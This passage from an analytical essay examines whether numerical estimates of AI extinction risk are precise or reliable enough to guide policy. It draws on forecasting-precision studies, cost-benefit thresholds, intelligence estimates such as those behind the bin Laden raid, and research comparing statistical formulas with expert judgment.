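- Seven equal bins, for an older set of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".
- Seven unequal bins, for the official phrases of 2015, with narrow bins at the ends (up to 5% and from 95%) and wider ones for "unlikely" (20–45%) and "likely" (55–80%).

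The effect is easy to work out for three forecasts of 3%, 12% and 23%. Assume that they are exactly right, so that events given 3% happen 3% of the time. The expected Brier score of a forecast p, when the true chance is q, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Before rounding, p equals q and only the second term remains, which averages 0.104 over the three forecasts. Rounding adds the first term, the squared distance that the forecast has moved:

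| Forecast | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | becomes 7.1%, adds 0.0017 | becomes 16.7%, adds 0.0187 | becomes 25%, adds 0.0484 |
| 12% | becomes 7.1%, adds 0.0024 | becomes 16.7%, adds 0.0022 | becomes 25%, adds 0.0169 |
| 23% | becomes 21.4%, adds 0.0002 | becomes 16.7%, adds 0.0040 | becomes 25%, adds 0.0004 |
| Average score worsens by | 1.4% | 8% | 21% |

Rounding can also improve a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is overconfident, and events they put at 3% happen 10% of the time. Rounding the forecast to 7.1% brings it closer to the true frequency and improves the expected score. Because a coarse scale can help overconfident forecasters in this way, the researchers could not know in advance whether rounding would improve or worsen the scores.

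Most of them got worse. The table gives the average loss of accuracy per question, with the median question in brackets:

| Group | Seven bins, 2015 version | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Alone, no training | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Team, training | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
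| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding forecasts into two or three bins clearly loses information, even for untrained people working alone. Rounding into seven bins makes most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy on every scale because their forecasts had the most detail to lose, but percentages make their losses look larger than they were. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still fairly good.

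Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing their accuracy. For the average superforecaster, this was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. People with training or teammates could use slightly finer scales than others of similar accuracy. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no clear difference.

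Nine points is much coarser than some accounts of superforecasters suggest. Collins's review, *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, reports that superforecasters distinguish between 63% and 65%, and that people who forecast in single percentage points are more accurate than people who stick to fives or tens. The difference in accuracy may only mean that careful people like exact numbers. In the 2018 study, people who avoided multiples of ten did not lose more accuracy from rounding than other equally accurate forecasters. But nine points is not necessarily the limit of what superforecasters can distinguish, because a small loss from rounding is detectable only when someone has made a great many forecasts.

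### Small probabilities and distant dates

Most estimates of AI extinction risk are small probabilities, for which the results were mixed. Friedman and colleagues separately tested the effect of rounding all forecasts between 0 and 14% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins. Across all forecasters, this rounding worsened the average Brier score by 3.4% but slightly improved the score on the median question. Under the logarithmic rule, which punishes confident errors more, it improved both the average (by 1.1%) and the median (by 7.5%). Ordinary forecasters' most extreme numbers were therefore about as likely to be misleading as informative. Superforecasters' small probabilities did contain useful detail, since rounding them worsened the Brier score by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question.

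That is encouraging for anyone who prefers superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, but little can be concluded about those estimates because the bin is wide enough to contain the AI experts' median of 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the skeptic's one in a million. niplav objects to measuring precision in percentage points for this reason. On that scale, 96% is as far from 99.99999% as 51% is from 54.99999%, although the first gap separates an everyday forecast from near-total certainty. niplav would use the logarithm of the odds, which treats every doubling of the odds as an equal step. Going from 50% to 54% is then about a quarter of a step, from 0.38% to 3% about three steps, and from one in a million to 1% about thirteen. Nobody has shown that forecasters can reliably distinguish between risks at the bottom of this scale.

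Detail also mattered less when the event was further away. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* covers forecasts made an average of 76 days before their questions closed. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), breaks down the losses from rounding by time, using 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. With the easiest late forecasts excluded, rounding to three bins worsened the average score by 29.2% for forecasts made less than a month ahead and by 6.2% for those made at least 83 days ahead. With seven equal bins, the loss fell from 4.8% to 1.2%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Part of this decline comes from measuring losses as percentages, because distant forecasts had worse scores to begin with. The results still give no reason to expect fine distinctions to remain informative over 75 years.

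The study is good evidence against the general claim that numbers add nothing to words in political forecasting. Even there, one weakness is that the forecasters never used the verbal scales themselves, so the researchers had to guess what they would have meant. For example, turning "moderate confidence" into 50% understates the forecasts of analysts who use the phrase for things they think are likely. Applying the result to AI is a larger problem. IARPA's questions resolved within about a year and were meant to avoid very high or very low probabilities. Rounding hurt the scores because the original numbers were fairly accurate, which the researchers could check. Nobody can score an AI extinction probability before and after rounding, so the study does not support the second digit in 0.38%.

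### False precision

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain of "pseudo-precise numbers". The US National Intelligence Council raised the same worry in 2007, explaining that exact figures would imply "more rigor than we intend". A listener may reasonably assume that someone who says 12.4% has studied the matter more closely than someone who says 10%, and might trust the first person over a real expert who uses round numbers.

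The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is misleadingly precise, since it comes from one group and a similar group could easily have produced 0.3% or 0.5%. A forecaster can meet this complaint by rounding. Rounding 0.38% to 0.4% changes it by about 5%, which is trivial when the AI experts' median is eight times as high. The rounding has to keep the first significant digit, because "zero" would be a much stronger claim than the forecasters made.

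When forecasters round their estimates, a listener can't tell whether "10%" means exactly 10% or anything from 5% to 20%. Rounding also makes small changes harder to track. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the example of an analyst who thinks that nonlethal aid has a 30% chance of helping Ukraine contain Russian-backed separatists. A slightly encouraging report might justify raising this to 32%. Several such reports could add up to a large change, but an analyst who thinks only in phrases may never move from "unlikely" to "even chance". Forecasters could still track small changes by keeping the exact figure in their own notes and publishing the rounded one.

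A range is more informative than a rounded number because it shows the uncertainty. The forecaster can also say how far the estimate might move, for example "1%, but another month of research could easily take me to 0.3% or 3%". Officials might fear that they would lose the public's trust by admitting so much doubt. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarizes research finding that people who see uncertainty in numerical form become less confident in the number but do not lose trust in its source. People should react the same way to an AI extinction probability, although a personal judgment about AI may not affect them in the same way as a fact with a margin of error.

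Forecasters can avoid overstating what they know by giving ranges and rounding their estimates, but they may still know too little for the estimates to be useful.

### When a rough estimate settles a choice

Forecasters can defend rough estimates even if they concede that neither the first digit nor the second is reliable. Many decisions depend only on whether a risk is above or below some threshold, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten may still be enough to tell.

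If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, a policy that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test when the risk is greater than

C / (r × L)

Let L be $1,000 trillion, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A government is considering a $1 billion program for testing AI models, which would remove 1% of the risk. It is also considering a long pause in AI development, which would cost $10 trillion in lost output and remove half the risk. Its advisers put the risk at about 1% but say they could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

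| | Testing program | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Threshold | 0.01% | 2% |
| Expected loss prevented if the risk is 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.5 trillion |
| If the risk is 1% | $100 billion | $5 trillion |
| If the risk is 10% | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |

The advisers' whole range is above the threshold for the testing program, which prevents losses worth at least ten times its cost, so more research into the exact risk would not change the decision to run it. For the pause, the threshold falls within the range. A pause would not be worth its cost at 0.1% or 1% but would be well worth it at 10%, so the rough estimate isn't enough to decide, and the government has good reason to want a better one.

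The example assumes that the government knows what each policy would achieve. If the testing program removed only a thousandth of 1% of the risk, its threshold would be 10%. If a pause made a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions might, no level of risk would justify it. The policies they favor would help even if the risk were negligible, so their threshold is zero. The testing program's threshold would also be zero if it also prevented $1 billion in losses from ordinary fraud and accidents.

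Critics can also reply that estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. In Hickman's example, the skeptic puts the risk at one in a million and the worried person puts it at 10%, a factor of 100,000 apart. At one in a million, the testing program prevents an expected loss of only $10 million, a hundredth of its cost. The range of estimates therefore straddles the threshold for even this cheap policy, as it does for any policy whose threshold falls between the two estimates. When informed people disagree this much, saying that the answer is somewhere in their range settles few of the choices that governments argue about.

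A Bayesian would say that the government can take a weighted average over the range. Suppose it thinks that one of these two people must be right. The testing program is worth its cost if the worried person has at least about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, because 0.1% of 10% is 0.01%. The pause requires a 20% chance. This makes the problem more manageable, since an official may be sure that this chance is above 1 in 1,000 with no idea whether it is above 20%. But the weights are judgments too, and if the potential loss is large enough, a tiny weight on the highest estimate would justify almost any measure.

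Averages can also hide how uncertain an estimate is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If the government in the example used this figure, it would reject the pause, because 1.6% is below 2%. But a modest change in Bates's assumptions could reverse that decision, so the government should not treat the 1.6% as settling it. The testing program would remain worthwhile even after a much larger change.

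### One bit

Liron Shapira, who had accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, made a more modest case for asking people their p(doom) in 2026. He argued that the answer may give only about one bit of information, but an important one to have at the start of a conversation. He granted that if nearly everyone put p(doom) between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his podcast guests dispute the question or give a figure far outside that range, such as 0.1%.

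A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two thirds inside it, learning which group a guest is in gives 0.92 bits, so Shapira's figure is about right. His best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball. He said the debate became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks this difference explains most of their disagreement about policy.

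It may, but the influence could also run the other way, because people who dislike regulation may be inclined to give low numbers. The single bit also doesn't separate some people who should disagree about policy. A guest who says 5% is outside Shapira's range, as Ball is, yet the pause in the example above would be worthwhile at 5% and not at 0.1%. And a guest who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people might honestly say "almost zero" if they took "doom" to mean extinction.

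A guest's estimate mainly gives information about the guest. It helps an interviewer decide what to ask next, and it could help a congressional committee find out why its witnesses disagree. An official who hears Tegmark's and Ball's answers learns why they want different laws, but has no more reason than before to think that the risk is 90% or 0.1%. To learn about the risk itself, the official would need reason to think that one of them is the better judge of it.

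## National security decisions made with explicit probabilities

Defenders of AI risk estimates can point to precedent, because governments already make grave, one-off choices based on subjective probabilities. Presidents, for example, often have to act before they know which of their advisers is the better judge. *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, a book chapter, argues that virtually all important assessments of uncertainty in international politics are subjective, and that calling them meaningless has implications no foreign policy analyst could accept. Mellers and colleagues extend the point to domestic policy, where beliefs about unique events underlie decisions such as raising the federal minimum wage. If this argument is right, a government would need a reason other than subjectivity, such as weak evidence, to exclude an estimate of the probability that AI causes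 human extinction.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In the fall of 2010, US intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had reportedly found it by following a man they took to be bin Laden's former courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". The evidence would also have fit another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse living there.

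Obama asked for more intelligence and later for odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, take the answers from the journalist Mark Bowden. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most estimates were about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest estimate to a "Red Team" of analysts told to challenge the evidence. WUSF (2014), a radio station, reports the team leader's figure as 90% or 95%. emptywheel's *WH stenographer: Obama took big risk in deciding to go after bin Laden* (2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who attributes an estimate of about 40% to Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center.

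Morell told Obama that the advisers disagreed because they had different past experiences, not different information. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism officials had recently been successful.

The spread frustrated Obama, who complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on about 50/50. He approved the raid, and in May 2011 US forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him. A week later, Obama called the raid "a 55-45 situation" on television. *The Point Of Probabilities*, published by the economist John Kay, rejects Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading and stresses that Obama decided without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If Kay is right, the raid is a poor example of a decision based on a probability. But Obama did ask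 for numbers, and he later used one to explain how hard the choice had been.

### What an average would have given

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have combined the estimates. Suppose one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%, and someone draws from one of them without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. Someone who finds several estimates equally believable should likewise act on their average, which is 69% for estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.

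Obama gave the low estimates extra weight by settling on 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest he leaned toward caution, or fell back on 50% as people often do with complicated questions. They think a president should be cautious when weighing the consequences of being wrong, but should not also adjust the probability. They would also have discounted the Red Team's figure, because the team had been told to be skeptical.

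Other reasonable ways of combining the numbers give similar answers:

| Method | Chance that bin Laden is there |
|---|---|
| Average of the four figures | 69% |
| The same, with 30% as the lowest figure | 66% |
| The same, without the lowest figure | 78% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 75% |

The last method is the Good Judgment Project's without the final step, which pushes the result away from 50%. That step would have been wrong here because the advisers had all seen the same evidence. When people have different evidence, a plain average can be badly off. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both should be at about 84%,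 far above the 35% average of the two estimates.

The choice of averaging method matters more for AI. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the XPT ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The average of those three figures is 5.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.1%. An official who wanted to follow Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice would first have to choose between these two results, which differ by more than a factor of two.

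### Whether the raid needed a precise number

Let B be the benefit of a raid that finds bin Laden and K the cost of raiding the wrong house. If nothing else matters, the raid is worthwhile when the probability that he is there is greater than

K / (B + K)

If the benefit of finding him was twice the harm of a mistaken raid, a raid was justified at any probability above 33%, and every estimate except the 30% was above that threshold. If the harm was twice the benefit, the threshold rises to 67%, so an average of 69% would justify the raid but 50% would not.

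Obama went ahead believing the chance was 50% or 55%. If he was consistent, his threshold was no higher than that, and any figure in the table would have led him to the same decision. A rough estimate was therefore enough, but this was partly because the advisers' highest main estimate was only 2.4 times their lowest. By contrast, the XPT experts' 12% is 48 times their 0.25%.

Obama also had to decide when to act. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations in which analysts give a 70% chance today but expect to learn different amounts within a month. The last column assumes that B and K are equal, so that the threshold is 50%, and shows what waiting would be worth as a share of B:

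| What the month might bring | Chance of learning he is not there | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0% | 0 |
| Usually a rise to 80%, sometimes a fall to 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Proof that he is there (35%) or no change (50%) | 15% | 15% |

Waiting helps only if it might change the decision, which here means preventing a raid on the wrong house. Obama had to weigh that benefit against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave. By the spring of 2011, the agencies had tried every practical way of learning more, so the real situation had come to resemble the first row.

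### Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

Theodore Sorensen, a close aide to John F. Kennedy, wrote in his 1965 biography of the president that Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This shows that a president thought about an unprecedented danger in terms of odds, but he gave them after the crisis, so they may not have guided his choice of a naval blockade over air strikes. It is also unclear whether he meant any war with the Soviet Union or only a nuclear one.

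In the fall of 2022, according to Woodward's 2024 book *War*, US intelligence estimated about a 50% chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded its troops around Kherson. Estimates earlier in the war had been much lower. The White House warned Moscow of the consequences through several channels. In November the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro without being surrounded, so the estimate can't be checked against an outcome.

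The overall chance of nuclear use by this route was lower than 50%, since Ukraine might not have surrounded the troops. The number may have made the warnings more urgent. But it came with alarming intelligence, and officials might have sent the same warnings if they had instead read that nuclear use was "a serious possibility".

These cases show officials using odds for events with little or no precedent. They can't show that the odds were any good.

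### How accurate such estimates are

The best evidence in favor of national security estimates comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts judged the outcomes.

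The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The analysts were also underconfident, giving probabilities that were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that reading the analysts' 75% as 90%, and their 90% as certainty, would have brought the forecasts much closer to the actual frequencies. But they fitted this correction to the same forecasts, and they warn other agencies against copying it without studying their own forecasts.

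Barnes had run the unit's trial of numerical probabilities, so he was partly assessing his own work. He and Mandel also had to exclude forecasts that were too vague to score, but the results stayed good when they counted them as uncertain. Easy questions might also explain the good results. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up in which 2,013 of 3,622 extracted forecasts could be scored, again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident. It found no sign that easy topics were the main explanation.

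These forecasts covered about a year ahead at most. The study shows that analysts can produce good probabilities, but the unit left the numbers out of its finished reports, so the study can't show whether seeing them helps ministers make better decisions.

The results for individual officials are much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they studied at four defense colleges. Most of their 63,130 judgments were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller number were forecasts.

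| | Officials' judgments | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Statements given a 90% chance | 57% were true | 90% if well calibrated |
| Statements given a 10% chance | 32% were true | 10% if well calibrated |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.250 for always answering 50% |

About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but overconfidence lowered their scores by more than that knowledge raised them. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

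A two-minute explanation of earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a large effect for so little effort, although the trained group would still have done better by always answering 50%.

Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement they had to assess. He asked some of them for the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, though the total should have been no more than 100%. Someone who is asked for the chance that AI causes extinction might similarly give too high a number. But the statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true far more often than that, which is a reason to distrust low numbers. Neither result shows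 whether AI estimates are too high or too low.

The two studies measured different things. Specialists made the Canadian forecasts, consulting colleagues and defending their conclusions to managers and skeptical readers. Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects, and he says his results describe their intuitions rather than real decisions. He suggests that an organization's procedures may correct, or even overcorrect, people's natural overconfidence. An estimate from a short survey of AI researchers therefore deserves less trust than one that specialists have argued over for months. Participants in the XPT did argue for months, but they did not have to answer to a government that would act on their forecasts.

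Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not routinely check the accuracy of their forecasts. If officials could use only estimates from people with a measured track record, they would have to ignore much of the advice they now receive on war and terrorism. Critics can answer that the agencies should start measuring their accuracy, and that relying on one kind of unchecked estimate does not justify accepting another.

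### Three kinds of confidence

Obama's advisers gave him probabilities without making clear how much confidence each one deserved. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts:

- Reliability of the available evidence: how far the estimate depends on facts about the case, and how far on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how much sensible people could disagree about the probability.
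- Responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate might change if the decision maker waited and paid for more research.

Someone can be nearly certain and still lack good evidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a nuclear weapons program. But he gave the judgment low confidence because the CIA had not found the program's other parts. Bush decided not to attack, saying his policy required an imminent threat. He also had time to wait, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. Israel destroyed it later that year.

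Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials care about these distinctions. They gave 223 officials at the National War College three hypothetical decisions, including whether to raid a building with a 60% or 75% chance of containing hostages, and randomly varied the three kinds of confidence. All three affected the officials' views. Responsiveness, or how much more research could change the estimate, had the largest effect on whether they wanted to wait. But even when more research was unlikely to change the estimate, officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts disagreed (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3).

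AI extinction estimates do poorly on the first two parts, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The estimates behind the raid did not do especially well on them either, because the evidence was circumstantial and the advisers' estimates ranged from 30% to 95%. But the advisers' disagreement had far less effect on the decision.

The critics do not claim that the estimates fail on responsiveness, and the estimates would pass that test over a short period if, as the critics expect, little new evidence turns up. A government would then gain little by delaying a decision for a few months to get a better estimate. It could gain more by waiting ten years, because people would by then have observed the behavior of much more capable AI systems. A delay that long might be sensible if the danger is distant, but it might be disastrous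 if the danger is close.

### How far the raid resembles AI policy

Analysts assessing Abbottabad had a particular compound to watch, but nobody can watch a future superintelligent AI. Defenders can reply that a decision maker who has to choose now should still use the best available probability, even if little evidence supports it. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that standard decision theory supports this. But they add that many people think a government should not cause harm without concrete evidence, and a president applied such a rule in the al-Kibar case. The reply is therefore more convincing for research and monitoring than for measures that impose heavy burdens.

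Obama also learned within hours whether bin Laden was there. Defenders can fairly say that this did not help him decide, and that Kennedy never found out whether his odds were right. But quick answers accumulate, so an agency that hunts many fugitives can eventually learn whether its 95% estimates are right about 95% of the time. Forecasters of human extinction cannot check their estimates this way.

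For Narayanan and Kapoor, the most important difference is that the raid put soldiers and the people in the compound at risk but did not restrict what the public could do. Officials in the War College experiment seemed to make the same distinction. Their average support for action, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.9 for the hostage rescue and 4.2 for a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, but only 2.7 for restricting air travel because of a reported plot. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the gap may have other causes.

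One answer is that many uses of an AI estimate restrict nobody. When Obama first heard about the compound where Osama bin Laden might be hiding, he ordered more intelligence. A government could likewise use a rough probability of AI catastrophe to decide how much to spend on research and early warning, while demanding much stronger evidence before it banned anything. A weaker answer is that governments already restrict people on the basis of uncertain beliefs about one-off events. Legislators vote on minimum wage increases, which limit what employers and workers can agree to, without knowing how many jobs will be lost. This is a weak precedent for AI because legislators can consult the results of earlier increases.

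## Formulas against expert judgment, and what they show about structured estimates

Obama's advisers weighed the evidence about the compound in Abbottabad by intuition and came to very different estimates. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether trained professionals or fixed formulas predict outcomes better when given the same facts about a case. Formulas have mostly done as well as professionals or better. Defenders of numerical AI risk estimates take this as a reason to break the question into steps, assign a probability to each and combine them arithmetically.

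### Seventy years of comparisons

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the narrow conditions under which Meehl compared professionals with formulas. The outcome has to be one of a few possibilities, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The professional and the formula get the same information, and the winner is whichever is more accurate on average over many cases. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed a clinician.

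In one of the earliest comparisons, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men who had come up for parole in Illinois prisons. He used 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offense and whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favorable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

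Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men. Their predictions of success on parole were correct 85% and 80% of the time, but their predictions of failure were correct only 30% and 51% of the time. For the formula, Recht gives 86% for successes and 51% for failures, while Meehl's own figures, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, are 76% and 69%. Unlike the formula, the psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside.

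In another study Meehl reviewed, counselors predicted students' grades no more accurately than a clerk who had much less information. The clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota from their high school rank and one aptitude test. The counselors had both of those facts, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The differences were not statistically significant.

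Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing formulas with professional judgment, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. He generalized cautiously because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, new crimes or recovery from severe mental illness.

Later reviews also favored formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons works out to 63 clear wins for the formula, 65 near-ties and 8 clear wins for the professional. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, formulas did better in 52% and professionals in 10%, with the rest about even. The typical margin is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation according to a survey across psychology, medicine,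 forensics and finance cited in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

Much of the older evidence on predicting crime is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews in 2021 and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had serious flaws. Many treated legal decisions as professionals' predictions, but a judge may refuse parole for reasons other than risk.

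The same group then fixed its methods in advance and ran a new meta-analysis of studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, and the tools again predicted better.

Some of these tools add up points, as Burgess did. Others only require the professional to rate a fixed list of risk factors before making an overall judgment. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports that both types are about equally accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the list rather than from adding up points. It also reports that 41% of the people these tools class as high risk for violence go on to commit a violent offense.

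Formulas don't always beat expert judgment. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial...*, a model correctly predicted whether patients would stop harming themselves in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for their therapists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, and their predictions showed no sign of improving as they treated more patients.

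### Why a simple sum does so well

A simple formula can match an expert's judgment, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed with graduate school admissions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asks how a committee should compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one who has 680 and 3.7. Test scores and grades are on different scales, so the first step is to convert each number into a distance from the average applicant.

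Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.2. A third predictor rates how selective the applicant's college was, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, the formula just adds the three distances:

| | Test score | Grades | College | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 (+2.0) | 3.3 (−1.0) | 3 (0) | +1.0 |
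| Applicant B | 680 (+0.6) | 3.7 (+1.0) | 4 (+1.0) | +2.6 |

B has the higher overall score. If the test score counts double, B still wins by 3.2 to 3.0, and A moves ahead only when the test score counts for more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the other criteria. Many disagreements about the weights would therefore not change the decision.

Dawes tested these three predictors on students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the students a few years later, though Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 students. The correlation was 0.38 for a formula with statistically fitted weights and 0.48 for one with equal weights.

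He and Bernard Corrigan went further and chose the weights at random. They kept only the signs right, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favor, and generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five sets of data. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome:

| What was predicted | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
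|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges in four of the five studies and equally well in the fifth. Equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in three of the four studies that allow the comparison, because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample unless it has at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

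The imitation formulas show most clearly what goes wrong with human judgment. Researchers fitted each formula to a judge's own ratings, so it contained no information that the judge lacked. In every study, the formulas still predicted better on average than the judges they imitated. They did better because a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person's answer also depends on mood, tiredness and the previous file.

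Inconsistent forecasts score worse even when they average out to the right number. If 70% of a group of applicants with identical files will succeed, a formula that gives each of them 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. An expert who arbitrarily gives half of them 50% and the other half 90% also averages 70% but has an expected score of 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. Recht calls the contest between formulas and experts "a rigged game" because he proves that, if the past resembles the future and only average scores count, the best forecast for any group with the same data is that group's success rate.

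Experts still have the important job of deciding which facts matter. Dawes thinks people are good at noticing and describing the right features but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. Meehl describes a similar case in which skilled readers of interview notes failed to predict clients' progress, but a crude index of the factors they had rated predicted it fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in new cases.

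These two studies are the best support for splitting a question about AI into parts, because the inputs were human judgments and the experts did better on the parts than on the whole. But the researchers could check whether combining the parts had worked.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something a person would notice at once. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. No table of moviegoing habits will include broken legs, because they are too rare.

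People see broken-leg exceptions too often. In a study of 543 college students, 14 counselors predicted first-year grades. Those who knew the formula's prediction and adjusted it tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the evidence for this was borderline. When an expert insisted that a case was different, Meehl suggested counting how often the expert had been right when making that claim before.

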